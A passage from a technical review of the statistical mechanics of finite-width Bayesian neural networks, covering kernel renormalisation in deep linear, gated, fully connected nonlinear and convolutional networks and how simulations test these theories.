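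The same formula shows that the expansion stops being useful once P is comparable to N. For labels of order one, the matrix yyᵀ has an eigenvalue of about P, whereas the eigenvalues of K are of order one when P is smaller than d but of the same order. The relative change along the labels is therefore about P/N, which is the load α. With N = 1,000, the correction is about 1% for 10 examples, but for 1,000 examples it is as large as the kernel itself. Higher-order terms are then no smaller, so the calculation has to treat P/N as a fixed number from the start.

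Depth causes a similar failure. In a random linear network of width N, each layer multiplies the squared length of the signal by a random factor with mean one and variance 2/N. After L layers, the relative variance of the squared length is (1 + 2/N)^L − 1. At N = 100 this is 0.10 for 5 layers and 1.69 for 50. *How Long Does Infinite Width Last?* (2026) likewise notes that deviations become significant when depth grows in proportion to width, and studies how long the approximation remains accurate in linear recurrent networks. *Deviations from the NTK Regime in CNNs under Joint Depth-Width Scaling* (2026) studies the question for convolutional networks.

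Even when P/N and L/N are small, an expansion around random, interchangeable hidden units cannot describe every kind of learning. In narrow networks, the specialised state can appear at a distance from the unspecialised one and replace it discontinuously. Corrections to the unspecialised state, at any order, describe only states close to it, so they do not reveal the specialised state.

### Gradient descent compared with its kernel limit

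For gradient descent, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks*, bounded the total effect of finite width instead of expanding it. They compared a deep network after T steps with gradient descent on the infinite-width kernel, using the same data and learning rate η. With high probability, and up to logarithmic factors, the squared difference between the two predictors on fresh inputs is at most a constant times

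C^L d (ηT)⁴ / N,

where C depends on the activation function. The proof adds up three errors. The network departs from its linear approximation around the initial weights. The weights move along the gradients of the full network, so the linear approximation does not exactly follow gradient descent on its own fixed kernel. Finally, that kernel differs from its infinite-width value. For stochastic gradient descent, the power of ηT rises to five and the gradient noise adds an error of order η.

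The theorem covers bounded, smooth activation functions, inputs on a sphere and fixed output weights. The hidden units of the last layer start in pairs with equal weights and opposite output weights, which makes the initial output zero and cancels the initial gradients of all earlier layers. The kernel in the comparison therefore contains only the last hidden layer's contribution.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues trained networks of width 64, 128, 256 and 512 on a fixed polynomial of degree two with d = 5, using five runs at each width. Wider networks stayed closer to the kernel's predictions throughout most of training, their weights moved less from their initial values, and their test errors approached that of the kernel. The theorem requires much larger widths. At fixed width, its bound grows sixteenfold when the training time doubles. To guarantee the best possible rate of learning for a moderately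 smooth target, the width must grow as P^2.5, which is about 30 million units for 1,000 examples, ignoring constants and the factor d.

The target was also easy for a kernel to learn, since polynomials of degree two on a sphere in five dimensions involve only 20 components. The experiment therefore confirms that networks approach the kernel limit in a case where a fixed kernel suffices. Zhou, Wang and colleagues restrict their analysis to this regime and leave networks with substantial feature learning as an open problem.

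## How finite width rescales the kernel of a deep linear network

Deep linear networks can be analyzed at fixed load α = P/N instead of by expanding in powers of 1/N. Li and Sompolinsky (2020) did this in *Statistical Mechanics of Deep Linear Neural Networks* for the Gibbs posterior over all the weights, with P, N and d growing together. They found that finite width multiplies the NNGP kernel by a single number, which depends on the labels.

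The result therefore describes networks trained with noise to equilibrium, not the path of gradient descent. The weight decay is proportional to the temperature, so at zero temperature the network fits its training labels exactly, and the prior only determines how probable each exact fit is.

### Removing one layer at a time

Consider a linear network with L hidden layers of N units, one output and a standard normal prior on every weight. For P training inputs of dimension d, the NNGP kernel at any depth is the P × P matrix K with entries x·x′/d. We write K̂_ℓ for the empirical kernel of layer ℓ and assume that K is invertible, which requires P ≤ d.

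For fixed hidden weights, the outputs on the training inputs are Gaussian under the prior, with covariance K̂_L. Integrating over the output weights leaves a distribution over the hidden weights alone, proportional to their prior times

exp[ −½ yᵀ(K̂_L + τI)⁻¹y − ½ log det(K̂_L + τI) ].

The next step is to integrate over the weights of the last hidden layer. A standard identity turns the expression above into a Gaussian integral over an auxiliary vector t, in which K̂_L appears only as tᵀK̂_L t. This is a sum with one independent term for each hidden unit, and averaging over all N units gives

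(1 + tᵀK̂_(L−1)t/N)^(−N/2).

The result depends on t only through the number tᵀK̂_(L−1)t/N. When N and P are large, one value of this number dominates the integral. The remaining expression has the same form as before, with a scalar multiple of K̂_(L−1) in place of K̂_L. Repeating this step removes one layer at a time, and after L steps only a scalar multiple of K is left. Li and Sompolinsky call this procedure backpropagating kernel renormalisation. It does not average over data sets, so the inputs need not be Gaussian and the labels need not come from a teacher.

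### The scalar equation

Bassetti, Gherardi and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning in Finite-Width Bayesian Deep Linear Networks with Multiple Outputs*, found a representation of the prior that gives the scalar more directly. Let a be the vector of output weights and W the weight matrix below it. For a given a, the entries of aᵀW/√N are independent Gaussian numbers with variance Q = |a|²/N. The two layers together therefore act like one layer of Gaussian output weights multiplied by √Q. Repeating the argument down to the input shows that a random deep linear network computes

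f(x) = √(Q₁Q₂⋯Q_L) u·x/√d,

where u is a standard normal vector and each Q_ℓ is an independent average of N squared standard normal numbers. However many weights the network has, its prior differs from that of a single linear unit only through L random factors.

Given these factors, the labels have covariance Q₁⋯Q_L K at zero temperature. Up to constants and terms that are negligible for large N, the logarithm of the posterior density of the factors is

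(N/2) Σ_ℓ (log Q_ℓ − Q_ℓ) − (P/2) Σ_ℓ log Q_ℓ − yᵀK⁻¹y/(2Q₁⋯Q_L).

The first sum comes from the prior and the rest from the labels. Every term is of order N, so the posterior concentrates at the maximum. Setting the derivative with respect to each Q_ℓ to zero shows that all the factors take the same value q, which satisfies

q = 1 − α + α r q^(−L), with r = yᵀK⁻¹y/P.

This is Li and Sompolinsky's equation for unit prior variance, and the renormalised kernel is q^L K. As α goes to zero, q goes to one and the renormalised kernel reduces to the NNGP kernel.

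r measures how badly the scale of the prior fits the labels. If the labels were drawn from the infinitely wide network, r would average 1. For noiseless labels from a random linear teacher, r is approximately the variance of the teacher's weights, so r = 4 means the teacher's weights are typically twice as large as the prior's.

With α = 0.5 and one hidden layer, the equation becomes q² − q/2 − r/2 = 0. The solution is q = 1.69 for r = 4, q = 1 for r = 1 and q = 0.68 for r = 0.25. The kernel grows when the labels are larger than typical under the prior and shrinks when they are smaller, but its scale moves only part of the way from 1 to r. More depth or a higher load brings the scale closer to r, as the values of q^L for r = 4 show.

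| Hidden layers L | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.23 | 1.69 | 2.37 |
| 2 | 1.40 | 2.10 | 2.95 |
| 5 | 1.79 | 2.76 | 3.50 |
| 20 | 2.66 | 3.54 | 3.86 |
| L → ∞ | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If every weight has prior variance s² instead of one, the kernel of an infinitely wide network is s^(2(L+1)) K, which vanishes or diverges with depth unless s = 1. At finite width, the labels can prevent this. Li and Sompolinsky showed that the kernel approaches a finite multiple of K as L grows if s²(1 − α) < 1. In their test on networks with a prior variance of 1.82 and 100 training examples, the error levelled off with depth at α = 0.5 but kept growing at α = 0.4.

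### Only the variance of the predictions changes

Let k(x) be the vector of kernel values between a new input x and the training inputs. At zero temperature, the average and variance of the prediction over the posterior are

f̄(x) = k(x)ᵀK⁻¹y

q^L [K(x, x) − k(x)ᵀK⁻¹k(x)].

Multiplying the kernel by a number multiplies k(x) by that number and divides K⁻¹ by it, so the number cancels from the average prediction. At zero temperature, the average prediction of a deep linear network is therefore the same at every width, depth and prior variance. Width and depth change only how much the predictions of individual networks scatter around this average.

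Hanin and Zlokapa (2022), in *Bayesian Interpolation with Deep Linear Networks*, give a geometric explanation. As in a single linear unit, an exact fit determines the part of the network's effective weight vector that lies in the span of the training inputs, and the part outside the span averages to zero. The labels can affect the outside part only through its length. In a single linear unit, the two parts are independent, so the labels provide no information about this length. In a deeper network, the two parts share the factors Q_ℓ, so the outside part tends to be longer when the part in the span is longer.

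To see the effect on the generalisation error, assume Gaussian inputs and a random linear teacher with weight variance T. Bassetti and colleagues note that Zavatone-Veth and colleagues used the replica method to average the earlier theory over random data. In this simple case, the scalar equation gives the average directly, because for large d the value of r settles at T + σ²/(1 − P/d). A network drawn from the posterior has the error

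e = ½ [ T(1 − P/d) + σ²(P/d)/(1 − P/d) + q^L(1 − P/d) ],

and without its last term this is the error of the average prediction. The table uses P = d/2. The finite network has N = d, so its load is 0.5.

| Teacher | r | Average prediction | One network, infinite width | One network, N = d, L = 1 | One network, N = d, L → ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0.25, no noise | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
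| T = 1, no noise | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| T = 4, no noise | 4 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.42 | 2.00 |
| T = 1, σ² = 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.70 |

Narrowing or deepening the network helps if the teacher is smaller than expected under the prior and hurts if it is larger. The last row shows that at zero temperature the network fits the label noise exactly, which raises r above the true variance of the teacher's weights and makes the predictions scatter more.

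As P approaches d, the noise term makes r diverge, but the scatter still shrinks to zero in proportion to (1 − P/d)^(1/(L+1)). The total error diverges because the error of the average prediction does, and changing the width or depth does not prevent this. With more examples than input dimensions, the least-squares solution is unique, so the posterior at zero temperature contains only one function.

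At positive temperature the cancellation is incomplete, because the average prediction becomes

q^L k(x)ᵀ(q^L K + τI)⁻¹y.

This is regression with the original kernel and ridge parameter τ/q^L, so width and depth now affect the average prediction in the same way as a change in regularisation. The equation for q also gains terms in τ. When Li and Sompolinsky evaluated the theory for clustered inputs with random labels, the best temperature was zero for P/d = 0.1 and 0.25 and positive for P/d = 0.75 and above.

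### The empirical kernel moves towards the labels

The renormalised kernel is proportional to K whatever the labels are, so one might conclude that the hidden layers learn nothing specific to the task. The empirical kernel shows otherwise. For one hidden layer, its posterior average is

⟨K̂⟩ = (1 − 1/N)K + yyᵀ/(qN).

The expansion in powers of 1/N gave the same formula with q = 1. Li and Sompolinsky describe the average kernel as unchanged to leading order, because each entry of the label term is of order 1/N. But for labels with mean square one, the term's eigenvalue along the label direction is α/q, which is comparable to the eigenvalues of K.

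The average prediction still does not change, because the kernel between x and a training input xᵤ also gains a label term, f̄(x)yᵤ/(qN). Kernel regression with both changes again gives exactly f̄(x). The new feature is the network's own average prediction, so it adds no information that the regression did not already have.

Different averages of the empirical kernel also behave differently. For α < 1, Li and Sompolinsky found

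⟨K̂_L⁻¹⟩ = K⁻¹/(1 − α)^L and ⟨yᵀK̂_L⁻¹y⟩ = yᵀK⁻¹y/q^L.

To leading order, the average inverse does not depend on the labels, but the second formula contains q and can be used to measure it in simulations. No single rescaled matrix reproduces all three averages. The renormalised kernel is the one that gives the correct distribution of predictions, but it does not represent the typical similarity between hidden activations.

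The average inverse diverges at α = 1. With fewer hidden units than examples, the empirical kernel has rank N and is no longer invertible. Adjusting the output weights alone then cannot fit P generic labels, so training must change the hidden weights until the label vector lies in the span of the hidden activations. But q and the generalisation error vary smoothly through α = 1.

Li and Sompolinsky made the label term visible by using a small prior variance of 0.01, which weakens the original kernel relative to it. They trained a linear network with three hidden layers of 1,000 units on 100 images of four handwritten digits. Six outputs encoded each digit and which of two pairs it belonged to. The sampled kernels developed blocks for the digits and the pairs, as predicted, and the label term was stronger in deeper layers.

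### Exact posteriors and effective depth

The representation with random factors holds at any finite width, so it also gives the exact posterior. For fixed factors the predictions are Gaussian, and the posterior is a mixture of these Gaussians, weighted by the probability of the factors given the labels. In a network with one hidden layer, α = 0.5 and r = 4, the exact average of the factor is 1.91 for N = 2 and 1.71 for N = 20, compared with 1.69 in the limit. The scalar equation can therefore be accurate for quite small networks.

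Hanin and Zlokapa had earlier expressed the posterior for a single output through Meijer G-functions, a family of special functions defined by contour integrals. Their formula covers any depth, any widths and any P up to d. Bassetti and colleagues recovered this formula from the random factors and, assuming that the terms containing the data approach a finite value per example, also recovered Li and Sompolinsky's equation.

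The exact formula let Hanin and Zlokapa study networks whose depth grows as well. If depth and data set are both large but much smaller than the width, and the prior variance is one, then depth, width and data affect the posterior only through the combination LP/N and the value of r. They call LP/N the effective depth of the posterior. In this limit q is close to one, so q − 1 is approximately log(q^L)/L. Substituting this into the scalar equation gives an equation for the rescaling F = q^L,

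F [1 + (log F)/(LP/N)] = r.

For r = 4, the approximation gives a rescaling of 1.25 at LP/N = 0.1, 2.22 at LP/N = 1, 2.68 at LP/N = 2 and 3.55 at LP/N = 10. At LP/N = 2, the full scalar equation gives 2.66 for 20 layers with P/N = 0.1 and 2.60 for 4 layers with P/N = 0.5, so the approximation remains useful when P is not much smaller than N.

The effective depth takes the form LP/N because it is the ratio of two variances. Under the prior, the logarithm of each random factor Q_ℓ has a variance of about 2/N, so the logarithm of the product of L factors has a variance of about 2L/N. The training labels provide an estimate of the same logarithm, with a variance of about 2/P. The prior therefore determines the scale of the predictions when LP/N is small, and the labels determine it when LP/N is large. For r close to one, log F is approximately log r multiplied by (LP/N)/(1 + LP/N), at any load.

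Hanin and Zlokapa also compared architectures by their Bayesian evidence, the probability density that a network's prior assigns to the training labels. For any fixed architecture, the prior variance with the highest evidence makes the rescaled variance equal to r. Finding that prior variance requires the labels, but networks whose depth grows in proportion to their width reach the same posterior with a prior variance of one, chosen without using the labels. With this prior, a network of fixed depth has evidence smaller by a factor exponential in N, unless r is one.

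They present this as a principled reason to prefer deep networks when the prior cannot depend on the data. The benefit is narrow because depth lets the network infer only one number from the labels. A single linear unit with prior variance r has the same posterior. High evidence also doesn't guarantee low error. In the table above, the infinitely deep network has the best-matched scatter for the teacher with T = 4, but a single draw from its posterior has the highest error in that row.

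### Several outputs turn the scalar into a matrix

A network with C outputs has a C × C matrix in place of r,

R = YᵀK⁻¹Y/P,

where Y has one column for each output. Li and Sompolinsky showed that at zero temperature the problem separates along the eigenvectors of R. Each eigenvalue obeys the scalar equation on its own. With one hidden layer and α = 0.5, a combination of outputs with eigenvalue 4 has its variance multiplied by 1.69, while one with eigenvalue 0.25 has its variance multiplied by 0.68.

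The average predictions still do not change, but the variance of the predictions now differs between directions in output space. An individual output usually mixes several of these directions, so its error can rise and then fall as the width or depth changes, which cannot happen in a network with only one output. At positive temperature, the equations for these directions become coupled.

In the exact representation, each factor Q_ℓ becomes a random C × C matrix, the average of N outer products of standard normal vectors. Bassetti and colleagues proved this for networks with more hidden units than outputs in every layer. If N goes to infinity at fixed P, these matrices approach the identity even under the posterior, so the labels do not affect them. Under mean-field parameterisation, with the temperature lowered in proportion to 1/N, their limits depend on the labels even at fixed P. For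 convolutional linear networks, which apply the same weights at every position of the input, the matrices are indexed by pairs of positions, so training can give some parts of an image more weight in the kernel than others.

### Gating units change the average prediction

Li and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Globally Gated Deep Linear Networks*, obtained a matrix in a different way, by making the network nonlinear in its inputs while keeping the trained parts linear. Their network has G gating units, which are fixed functions g_m(x) of the input. With one hidden layer it computes

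f(x) = (1/√(NG)) Σᵢ Σ_m a_(mi) g_m(x) hᵢ(x),

where hᵢ(x) is the linear activation of hidden unit i. Each hidden unit has a separate output weight for each gate, and all units share the same gates. If the gates switch on and off, different inputs pass through different sets of weights, so the network can fit nonlinear functions. When the hidden layers are wide enough, a network with L gated layers can fit up to d times (G + L − 1)!/(L!(G − 1)!) generic examples, compared with d for an ordinary linear network.

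For one hidden layer and unit prior variance, the renormalised kernel is

[g(x)ᵀU g(x′)/G] x·x′/d,

where U is a G × G matrix determined by the training data. Its entry for gates m and n is the posterior average of a_(mi)a_(ni) over the hidden units. At infinite width U is the identity, so every gate counts equally. At finite width, training can increase the weight of some gates and reduce that of others. This changes the shape of the kernel as well as its size, and the average prediction changes with it even at zero temperature.

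Whether the change helps depends on the teacher. Li and Sompolinsky divided the inputs into five groups and gave the student network gates that each responded to one group. When a ReLU teacher used all the groups equally, wider students had lower errors. When the teacher had larger weights on one group, narrower students did better because the entries of U for that group's gates grew, which selected the relevant features.

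In a second experiment, the network had two tasks with conflicting labels on the same images, and a task signal determined which gates were available. The two sets of gates partly overlapped, so the tasks interfered. Narrow networks reduced the kernel entries that linked the two tasks and had lower error than wide ones.

With enough gates, the predicted error in classifying handwritten digits as even or odd was comparable to that of a trained ReLU network of the same width. But the gates do not learn from the labels, so the model leaves out the training of nonlinear features. The theory also requires G and L to stay fixed as N grows. The size of the matrices grows as G^L, so adding layers to a network with a moderate number of gates can soon take it outside the range where the limit applies.

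### Simulations with linear and ReLU networks

Li and Sompolinsky tested the linear theory by running Langevin dynamics at a temperature of 0.001. The main test of width used networks with one hidden layer, 1,000 input dimensions and 300 training examples with noisy labels from a linear teacher. The test inputs were corrupted copies of the training inputs, which keeps the error low even with far fewer training examples than input dimensions. As the network widened, the error fell at a prior variance of 0.25 and rose at 1.69. The measured averages, variances and values of q followed the theory in both cases. Langevin simulations of gated networks also agreed closely with the theory for those networks, but gradient descent from random initial weights reproduced the trends and not always the values.

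For ReLU networks, Li and Sompolinsky proposed a heuristic that replaces K with the NNGP kernel of the ReLU network and keeps the scalar equation. Their motivation was that scaling the kernel of one ReLU layer scales the kernel of the next layer by the same factor, as in a linear network. A scalar may not be enough, however, because the shape of a nonlinear network's kernel could change too.

| Test of the ReLU heuristic | Inputs d | Examples P | Outcome |
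|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, noisy linear teacher | 400 | 100 | Good agreement |
| One hidden layer, handwritten zeros and ones | 784 | 100 | Good agreement |
| One hidden layer, noisy linear teacher, P > d | 100 | 200 | Good agreement |
| One hidden layer, very few inputs | 20 | 300 | Agreement only for wider networks |
| Several hidden layers, linear teacher or digits | 200 or 784 | 100 | Reasonable up to about five layers |

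The heuristic worked for some networks with only about a tenth as many hidden units as examples. The third row is more surprising, because a linear network could not fit noisy labels when P > d, and the ReLU network needs its nonlinearity to fit them.

With 20 inputs and 300 examples, the number of weights equals the number of examples at a width of about 15. The measured error peaked near this width, which the heuristic did not predict because it assumes that the error changes steadily with N. The heuristic was considerably more accurate than the infinite-width limit up to about five hidden layers, but it failed in deeper networks. Li and Sompolinsky attribute both failures to changes in the kernel that a single number cannot describe.

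## Kernel rescaling in deep nonlinear networks

Li and Sompolinsky's heuristic for ReLU networks substitutes the nonlinear network's NNGP kernel into the scalar equation for the linear network. It worked better than their derivation could explain, because the derivation removes one layer at a time, which requires every layer to be linear. A good argument now supports the heuristic for one hidden layer. For deeper networks, an approximation leads to the same equation for several activation functions, and sampling experiments show fairly precisely where it fails.

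### A central limit theorem over training examples

Take one hidden layer of N units with activation function g, one output and a standard normal prior on every weight. As in the linear case, the posterior depends on the empirical kernel K̂ through the average of exp(−½ tᵀK̂t) over random hidden weights, where the auxiliary vector t has one entry for each training example. Writing out the kernel gives

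tᵀK̂t = (1/N) Σᵢ zᵢ², with zᵢ = Σ_μ t_μ g(h_iμ),

where h_iμ is the pre-activation of unit i on example μ. In a linear network, each zᵢ is exactly Gaussian. In a nonlinear network it is a sum of P non-Gaussian terms, one for each training example. Pacelli, Ariosto and colleagues (2022), in *A statistical mechanics framework for Bayesian deep neural networks*, argued that this sum becomes Gaussian as P grows, provided that the inputs are only weakly correlated with one another. They rely on an extension of the Breuer–Major theorem, a central limit theorem for functions of correlated Gaussian variables. The infinite-width limit adds up many hidden units, whereas this argument adds up many training examples.

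Once zᵢ is Gaussian, only its variance tᵀK₁t matters, where K₁ is the NNGP kernel. The rest of the calculation is the same as for the linear network, with K₁ in place of K. At zero temperature, the average prediction equals that of the infinitely wide network, and the variance of the predictions is multiplied by the factor q that solves the scalar equation with r = yᵀK₁⁻¹y/P.

The Gaussian step fails for some vectors t. With erf units and pre-activations of variance one, each activation is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. If t has n equal entries on orthogonal inputs and zeros elsewhere, the relative variance of tᵀK̂t is (2 − 1.2/n)/N, compared with 2/N for Gaussian zᵢ. This is 0.8/N for n = 1 and 1.99/N for n = 100. Pacelli and colleagues assume that the exceptional vectors contribute negligibly, and conjecture that the result is then exact. Images of the same digit are strongly correlated,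 so for image data the main support comes from experiments.

Baglioni, Pacelli and colleagues (2024) ran those experiments in *Predictive power of a Bayesian effective action*, using Langevin dynamics on MNIST and greyscale CIFAR-10 images. The theory matched the generalisation error of erf networks across temperatures and widths, with small deviations in the narrowest networks. Finite networks did better than infinitely wide ones on MNIST but worse on CIFAR-10. At zero temperature, as in linear networks, finite width helps if r is below one and hurts if it is above. Lower temperatures always helped on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 the error curves for temperatures of 0.03 and 0.1 crossed as the width changed, as the theory predicted.

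Reducing the prior variance of the output weights lowered the error at every width and made it depend less on width. The zero-temperature formulas account for both effects. In these formulas, the variance of the predictions is proportional to the square root of this prior variance, while the average prediction depends on neither the prior variance nor the width.

### The equivalent Wishart ansatz

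In a deeper network, the random kernel of one layer passes through the nonlinearity of the next. Let Φ be the function that turns the kernel of one layer into the NNGP kernel of the layer above, so that applying Φ to K L times gives K_L. Pacelli and colleagues worked forward from the inputs and placed a factor q_ℓ after every application of Φ. With ReLU units, a factor only rescales the kernels of later layers, but with erf units it also changes their shape. In the earlier example with two inputs of correlation 0.5, a factor of 2 after the first layer of erf units lowers the correlation after the second from 0.479 to 0.472 and multiplies the variance there by 1.63 instead of 2.

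Baglioni, Keup and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a simpler approximation in which all the factors end up outside the kernel. It starts from the Wishart distribution. The average of the outer products of N independent Gaussian vectors, each with P entries and covariance V, is a P × P Wishart matrix R with mean V. For any fixed vector t, the ratio tᵀRt/tᵀVt is an average of N squared standard normal variables, so its distribution does not depend on t or V. In a deep linear network, the empirical kernel of each layer is exactly a Wishart matrix once the layer below is fixed, and the random factors Q_ℓ of the linear theory are these ratios.

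For a nonlinear network, the ansatz replaces two kinds of fluctuation. The weights feeding the last hidden layer make K̂_L fluctuate around Φ(K̂_(L−1)). The weights further down make K̂_(L−1) itself fluctuate, and those fluctuations reach the output only after passing through Φ. The ansatz treats K̂_L, Φ(K̂_(L−1)), Φ(Φ(K̂_(L−2))) and so on as Wishart matrices, each with the layer below held fixed. Applying the ratio property at every layer gives

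tᵀK̂_L t = Q_L tᵀΦ(K̂_(L−1))t = … = Q_L⋯Q₁ tᵀK_L t.

The P × P random matrices have dropped out, leaving L independent random numbers. Their posterior concentrates at the minimum of an effective action,

S = Σ_ℓ (q_ℓ − log q_ℓ) + (1/N) log det(I + QK_L/τ) + (1/N) yᵀ(τI + QK_L)⁻¹y, with Q = q₁⋯q_L.

The first sum comes from the prior and penalises moving the factors away from one. The other terms measure how badly a Gaussian process with kernel QK_L fits the labels. When all layers have the same width, all the q_ℓ are equal and the minimisation is over one variable. As the temperature τ goes to zero, the condition for the minimum becomes the scalar equation of the linear theory, with r = yᵀK_L⁻¹y/P.

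For ReLU, this is Li and Sompolinsky's heuristic, which is now part of a scheme that also covers other activation functions and positive temperatures. Some steps are better justified than others.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| For fixed hidden weights, the outputs are Gaussian with covariance K̂_L | Exact |
| The average of K̂_L, given the layer below, is Φ(K̂_(L−1)) | Exact |
| The corresponding averages for lower layers | Correct entry by entry as N → ∞ |
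| The fluctuations act like those of Wishart matrices | Assumed, and exact only for linear networks |
| The positive average activation of ReLU units makes no difference | Argued for large P and checked numerically |
| The effective action and the predictions | Derived from the steps above |

The word "equivalent" is needed in the fourth row because the diagonal entries of an erf network's kernel do not fluctuate like those of a Wishart matrix: their relative variance is 0.8/N in the example above. The ansatz requires the ratio to behave correctly only for the vectors t that dominate the posterior.

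ReLU activations are never negative, so their average adds to the kernel a term with an eigenvalue of order P. Pacelli and colleagues derived extra terms in the action for this case. Baglioni, Keup and colleagues recovered the same terms from a Wishart distribution with non-zero mean, and argued that these terms vanish as P grows because the large eigenvalue suppresses vectors t along the average activation. They saw small differences only with about 50 examples.

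They also tested the ansatz on untrained networks with one, three and five hidden layers, drawing 5,000 samples for each case. The distribution of the product Q approached the predicted one as N and P grew together. Individual layers of ReLU networks deviated from the prediction, but the deviations largely disappeared in the product. This test mostly covers typical values of the factors, whereas training selects values that are improbable under the prior. At N = 200 each factor has a prior standard deviation of 0.1, but a trained network with one hidden layer, α = 0.5 and r = 4 has q = 1.69, about seven standard deviations from one. A sample of 5,000 untrained networks is very unlikely to contain such a value, so comparisons with trained networks are a stronger test.

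### Trained networks with up to ten hidden layers

For these comparisons, Baglioni, Keup and colleagues gave every hidden layer 200 units and ran Langevin dynamics at a temperature of 0.1. The tasks were to separate zeros from ones in MNIST, to separate cars from planes in greyscale CIFAR-10 images, and to learn a linear teacher from Gaussian inputs with d = 300. The prior variance was 1 for the erf networks and 2 for the ReLU networks, where the larger value stops the kernel from shrinking with depth. They used up to 500 training examples, a load of 2.5.

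| Activation | Data | Agreement with the ansatz |
|---|---|---|
| erf | MNIST and CIFAR-10 | Good at all depths, with small discrepancies as the load rises |
| erf | Gaussian inputs, linear teacher | Good at lower loads; at load 2.5 the generalisation error is off by at most 5–8% in deep networks |
| ReLU | Gaussian inputs, linear teacher | Good at lower loads; breaks down at load 2.5 beyond three hidden layers |
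| ReLU | MNIST and CIFAR-10 | Still predictive at load 2.5 beyond three hidden layers |

The infinite-width theory was much less accurate, and on CIFAR-10 it often gave the wrong trend with depth. For ReLU networks on Gaussian data, its error curve crossed that of the ansatz at about three hidden layers, and the networks' error followed the ansatz on both sides of the crossing. An expansion to first order in 1/N cannot produce this crossing, because its correction is a constant times LP/N, which has the same sign at every depth. The ansatz therefore captures more than a small correction to the infinite-width theory.

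On Gaussian data at load 2.5, agreement was still very good with one hidden layer, but the mismatch grew gradually with depth. This suggests that small errors accumulate from layer to layer, though the mismatch could also come from fluctuations that differ between directions, which the ansatz ignores. The linear teacher is an easy rule, but a deep nonlinear student is badly matched to it, so the prior does not help the student here.

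### A sudden drop beyond five layers

The theory failed in a different way when Baglioni, Keup and colleagues lowered the temperature to 0.01 for ReLU networks trained on CIFAR-10 at load 2.5. The errors followed the theory up to five hidden layers. At six layers, the training and generalisation errors dropped abruptly, whereas the theory predicted a smooth change. The drop became sharper as width and data grew at fixed load, so it is unlikely to be an artefact of small networks. It also appeared with all four sampling algorithms used, which explore the weights in different ways.

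In the sampling histories, the errors initially settled, then fluctuated around stable values for a long time, up to millions of steps with Langevin dynamics. They later fell to lower values, and no run returned to the earlier ones. Averages over the long transient continue the trend from shallower networks and agree with the ansatz, so the theory describes a metastable state.

Narrow two-layer networks have a similar metastable state after specialisation becomes favourable. It is unknown whether the deep networks also specialise in some sense, and Baglioni, Keup and colleagues know of no mechanism that would explain the drop. Their standard measure of sampling error levelled off in both states, so a shorter run would have seemed to confirm the ansatz. At high load and large depth, a run that appears settled is therefore weaker evidence for the theory than it looks.

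### Why convolutional networks get a matrix

A fully connected hidden unit has one output weight, and with one hidden layer q is the average square of these weights under the posterior. A convolutional unit, or channel, applies the same small filter at n positions of the input and has a separate output weight for each position. With A channels, the network computes

f(x) = (1/√(An)) Σ_a Σᵢ v_ai g(h_ai(x)),

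where h_ai(x) is the response of filter a at position i. The products v_ai v_aj, averaged over channels, form an n × n matrix q, and the renormalised kernel is

(1/n) Σᵢⱼ q_ij K_ij(x, x′).

Here K_ij(x, x′) is the infinite-width covariance between the activation at position i of image x and the activation at position j of image x′. The gated linear networks had a matrix for the same reason, since each of their hidden units had several output weights.

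At infinite width, q is the identity matrix, so the kernel compares each patch only with the patch at the same position and gives every position equal importance. At finite width, training can give more weight to informative positions and make patches at different positions count as similar. In *Local Kernel Renormalization as a mechanism for feature learning* (2023), Aiudi, Pacelli and colleagues found that an entry q_ij moves away from its infinite-width value when the corresponding part of the kernel overlaps strongly with the labels. As in the gated networks, this can change the average prediction even at zero temperature.

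Local filters alone do not produce the effect. Aiudi and colleagues found it absent in a one-hidden-layer network with local connections but separate weights at each position. With separate weights, the activations at two positions share nothing that could produce a comparison between different patches.

Baglioni, Keup and colleagues extended the ansatz to deeper convolutional networks. The matrix becomes a product of contributions from all the layers, but its size depends only on the number of positions in the last layer. They tested the convolutional theory on networks with one hidden layer of erf units, using 500 MNIST images and filters that divided each flattened image into two or four patches. The errors of finite networks followed the predictions as the number of channels varied. The formula for deeper convolutional networks has not yet been tested this way.

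### Theories that keep a full kernel at every layer

Baglioni, Keup and colleagues also used mean-field parameterisation to test whether a single scalar can describe kernel rescaling in fully connected networks with strong feature learning. They trained ReLU networks with four hidden layers and up to 4,000 units per layer on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The empirical kernel of the last layer developed clear blocks for the two classes. The renormalised kernel was just the prior kernel multiplied by 0.119, without such blocks, yet it predicted the generalisation error well. In deep linear networks, too, a label term in the empirical kernel can have the same effect on predictions as a change of scale.

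Most of the improvement over standard parameterisation came from a smaller variance of the predictions; the error of the average prediction was similar. The scalar equation explains the smaller variance. Mean-field scaling divides the prior variance of the outputs by N, and at a fixed number of examples the labels offset only part of this reduction. For large N, the predicted variance at zero temperature therefore falls as 1/N. The evidence is weaker than for standard parameterisation because sampling is harder at the very low temperatures involved. In one run with N = 2,500, two independent chains had not converged to the same averages.

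The scalar theory cannot produce the blocks, because its kernel has the same shape whatever the labels are. Other theories treat the empirical kernel of every layer as an unknown P × P matrix. Fitting the labels favours hidden units whose activations help with the fit, which changes that layer's kernel. This in turn changes what the other layers must compute to fit the labels, so the equations for all the layers are coupled and must be solved together.

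*Separation of Scales and a Thermodynamic Description of Feature Learning* (Seroussi, Naveh and Ringel, 2021) derives such equations with a variational Gaussian approximation. It solves them numerically for a three-layer fully connected network and analytically for a two-layer convolutional one, and extends the approach to deeper convolutional networks on subsets of CIFAR-10. *Critical feature learning in deep neural networks* (Fischer, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) treats standard parameterisation, where the kernels adapt through finite-width fluctuations. It approximates these as Gaussian and obtains L coupled matrix equations. For networks with one hidden layer, *From Kernels to Features* (Rubin, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) connects the rescaling and adaptive descriptions and reduces the unknowns to P numbers, the average discrepancies between outputs and labels.

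These theories predict which training examples each layer learns to represent as similar. They also allow the kernel to change more in some directions than in others, which can improve the average prediction. For example, for the teacher with a single erf unit and P of order d, no value of q can bring the zero-temperature error below the infinite-width plateau of 0.0075, but a kernel aligned with the teacher's direction could.

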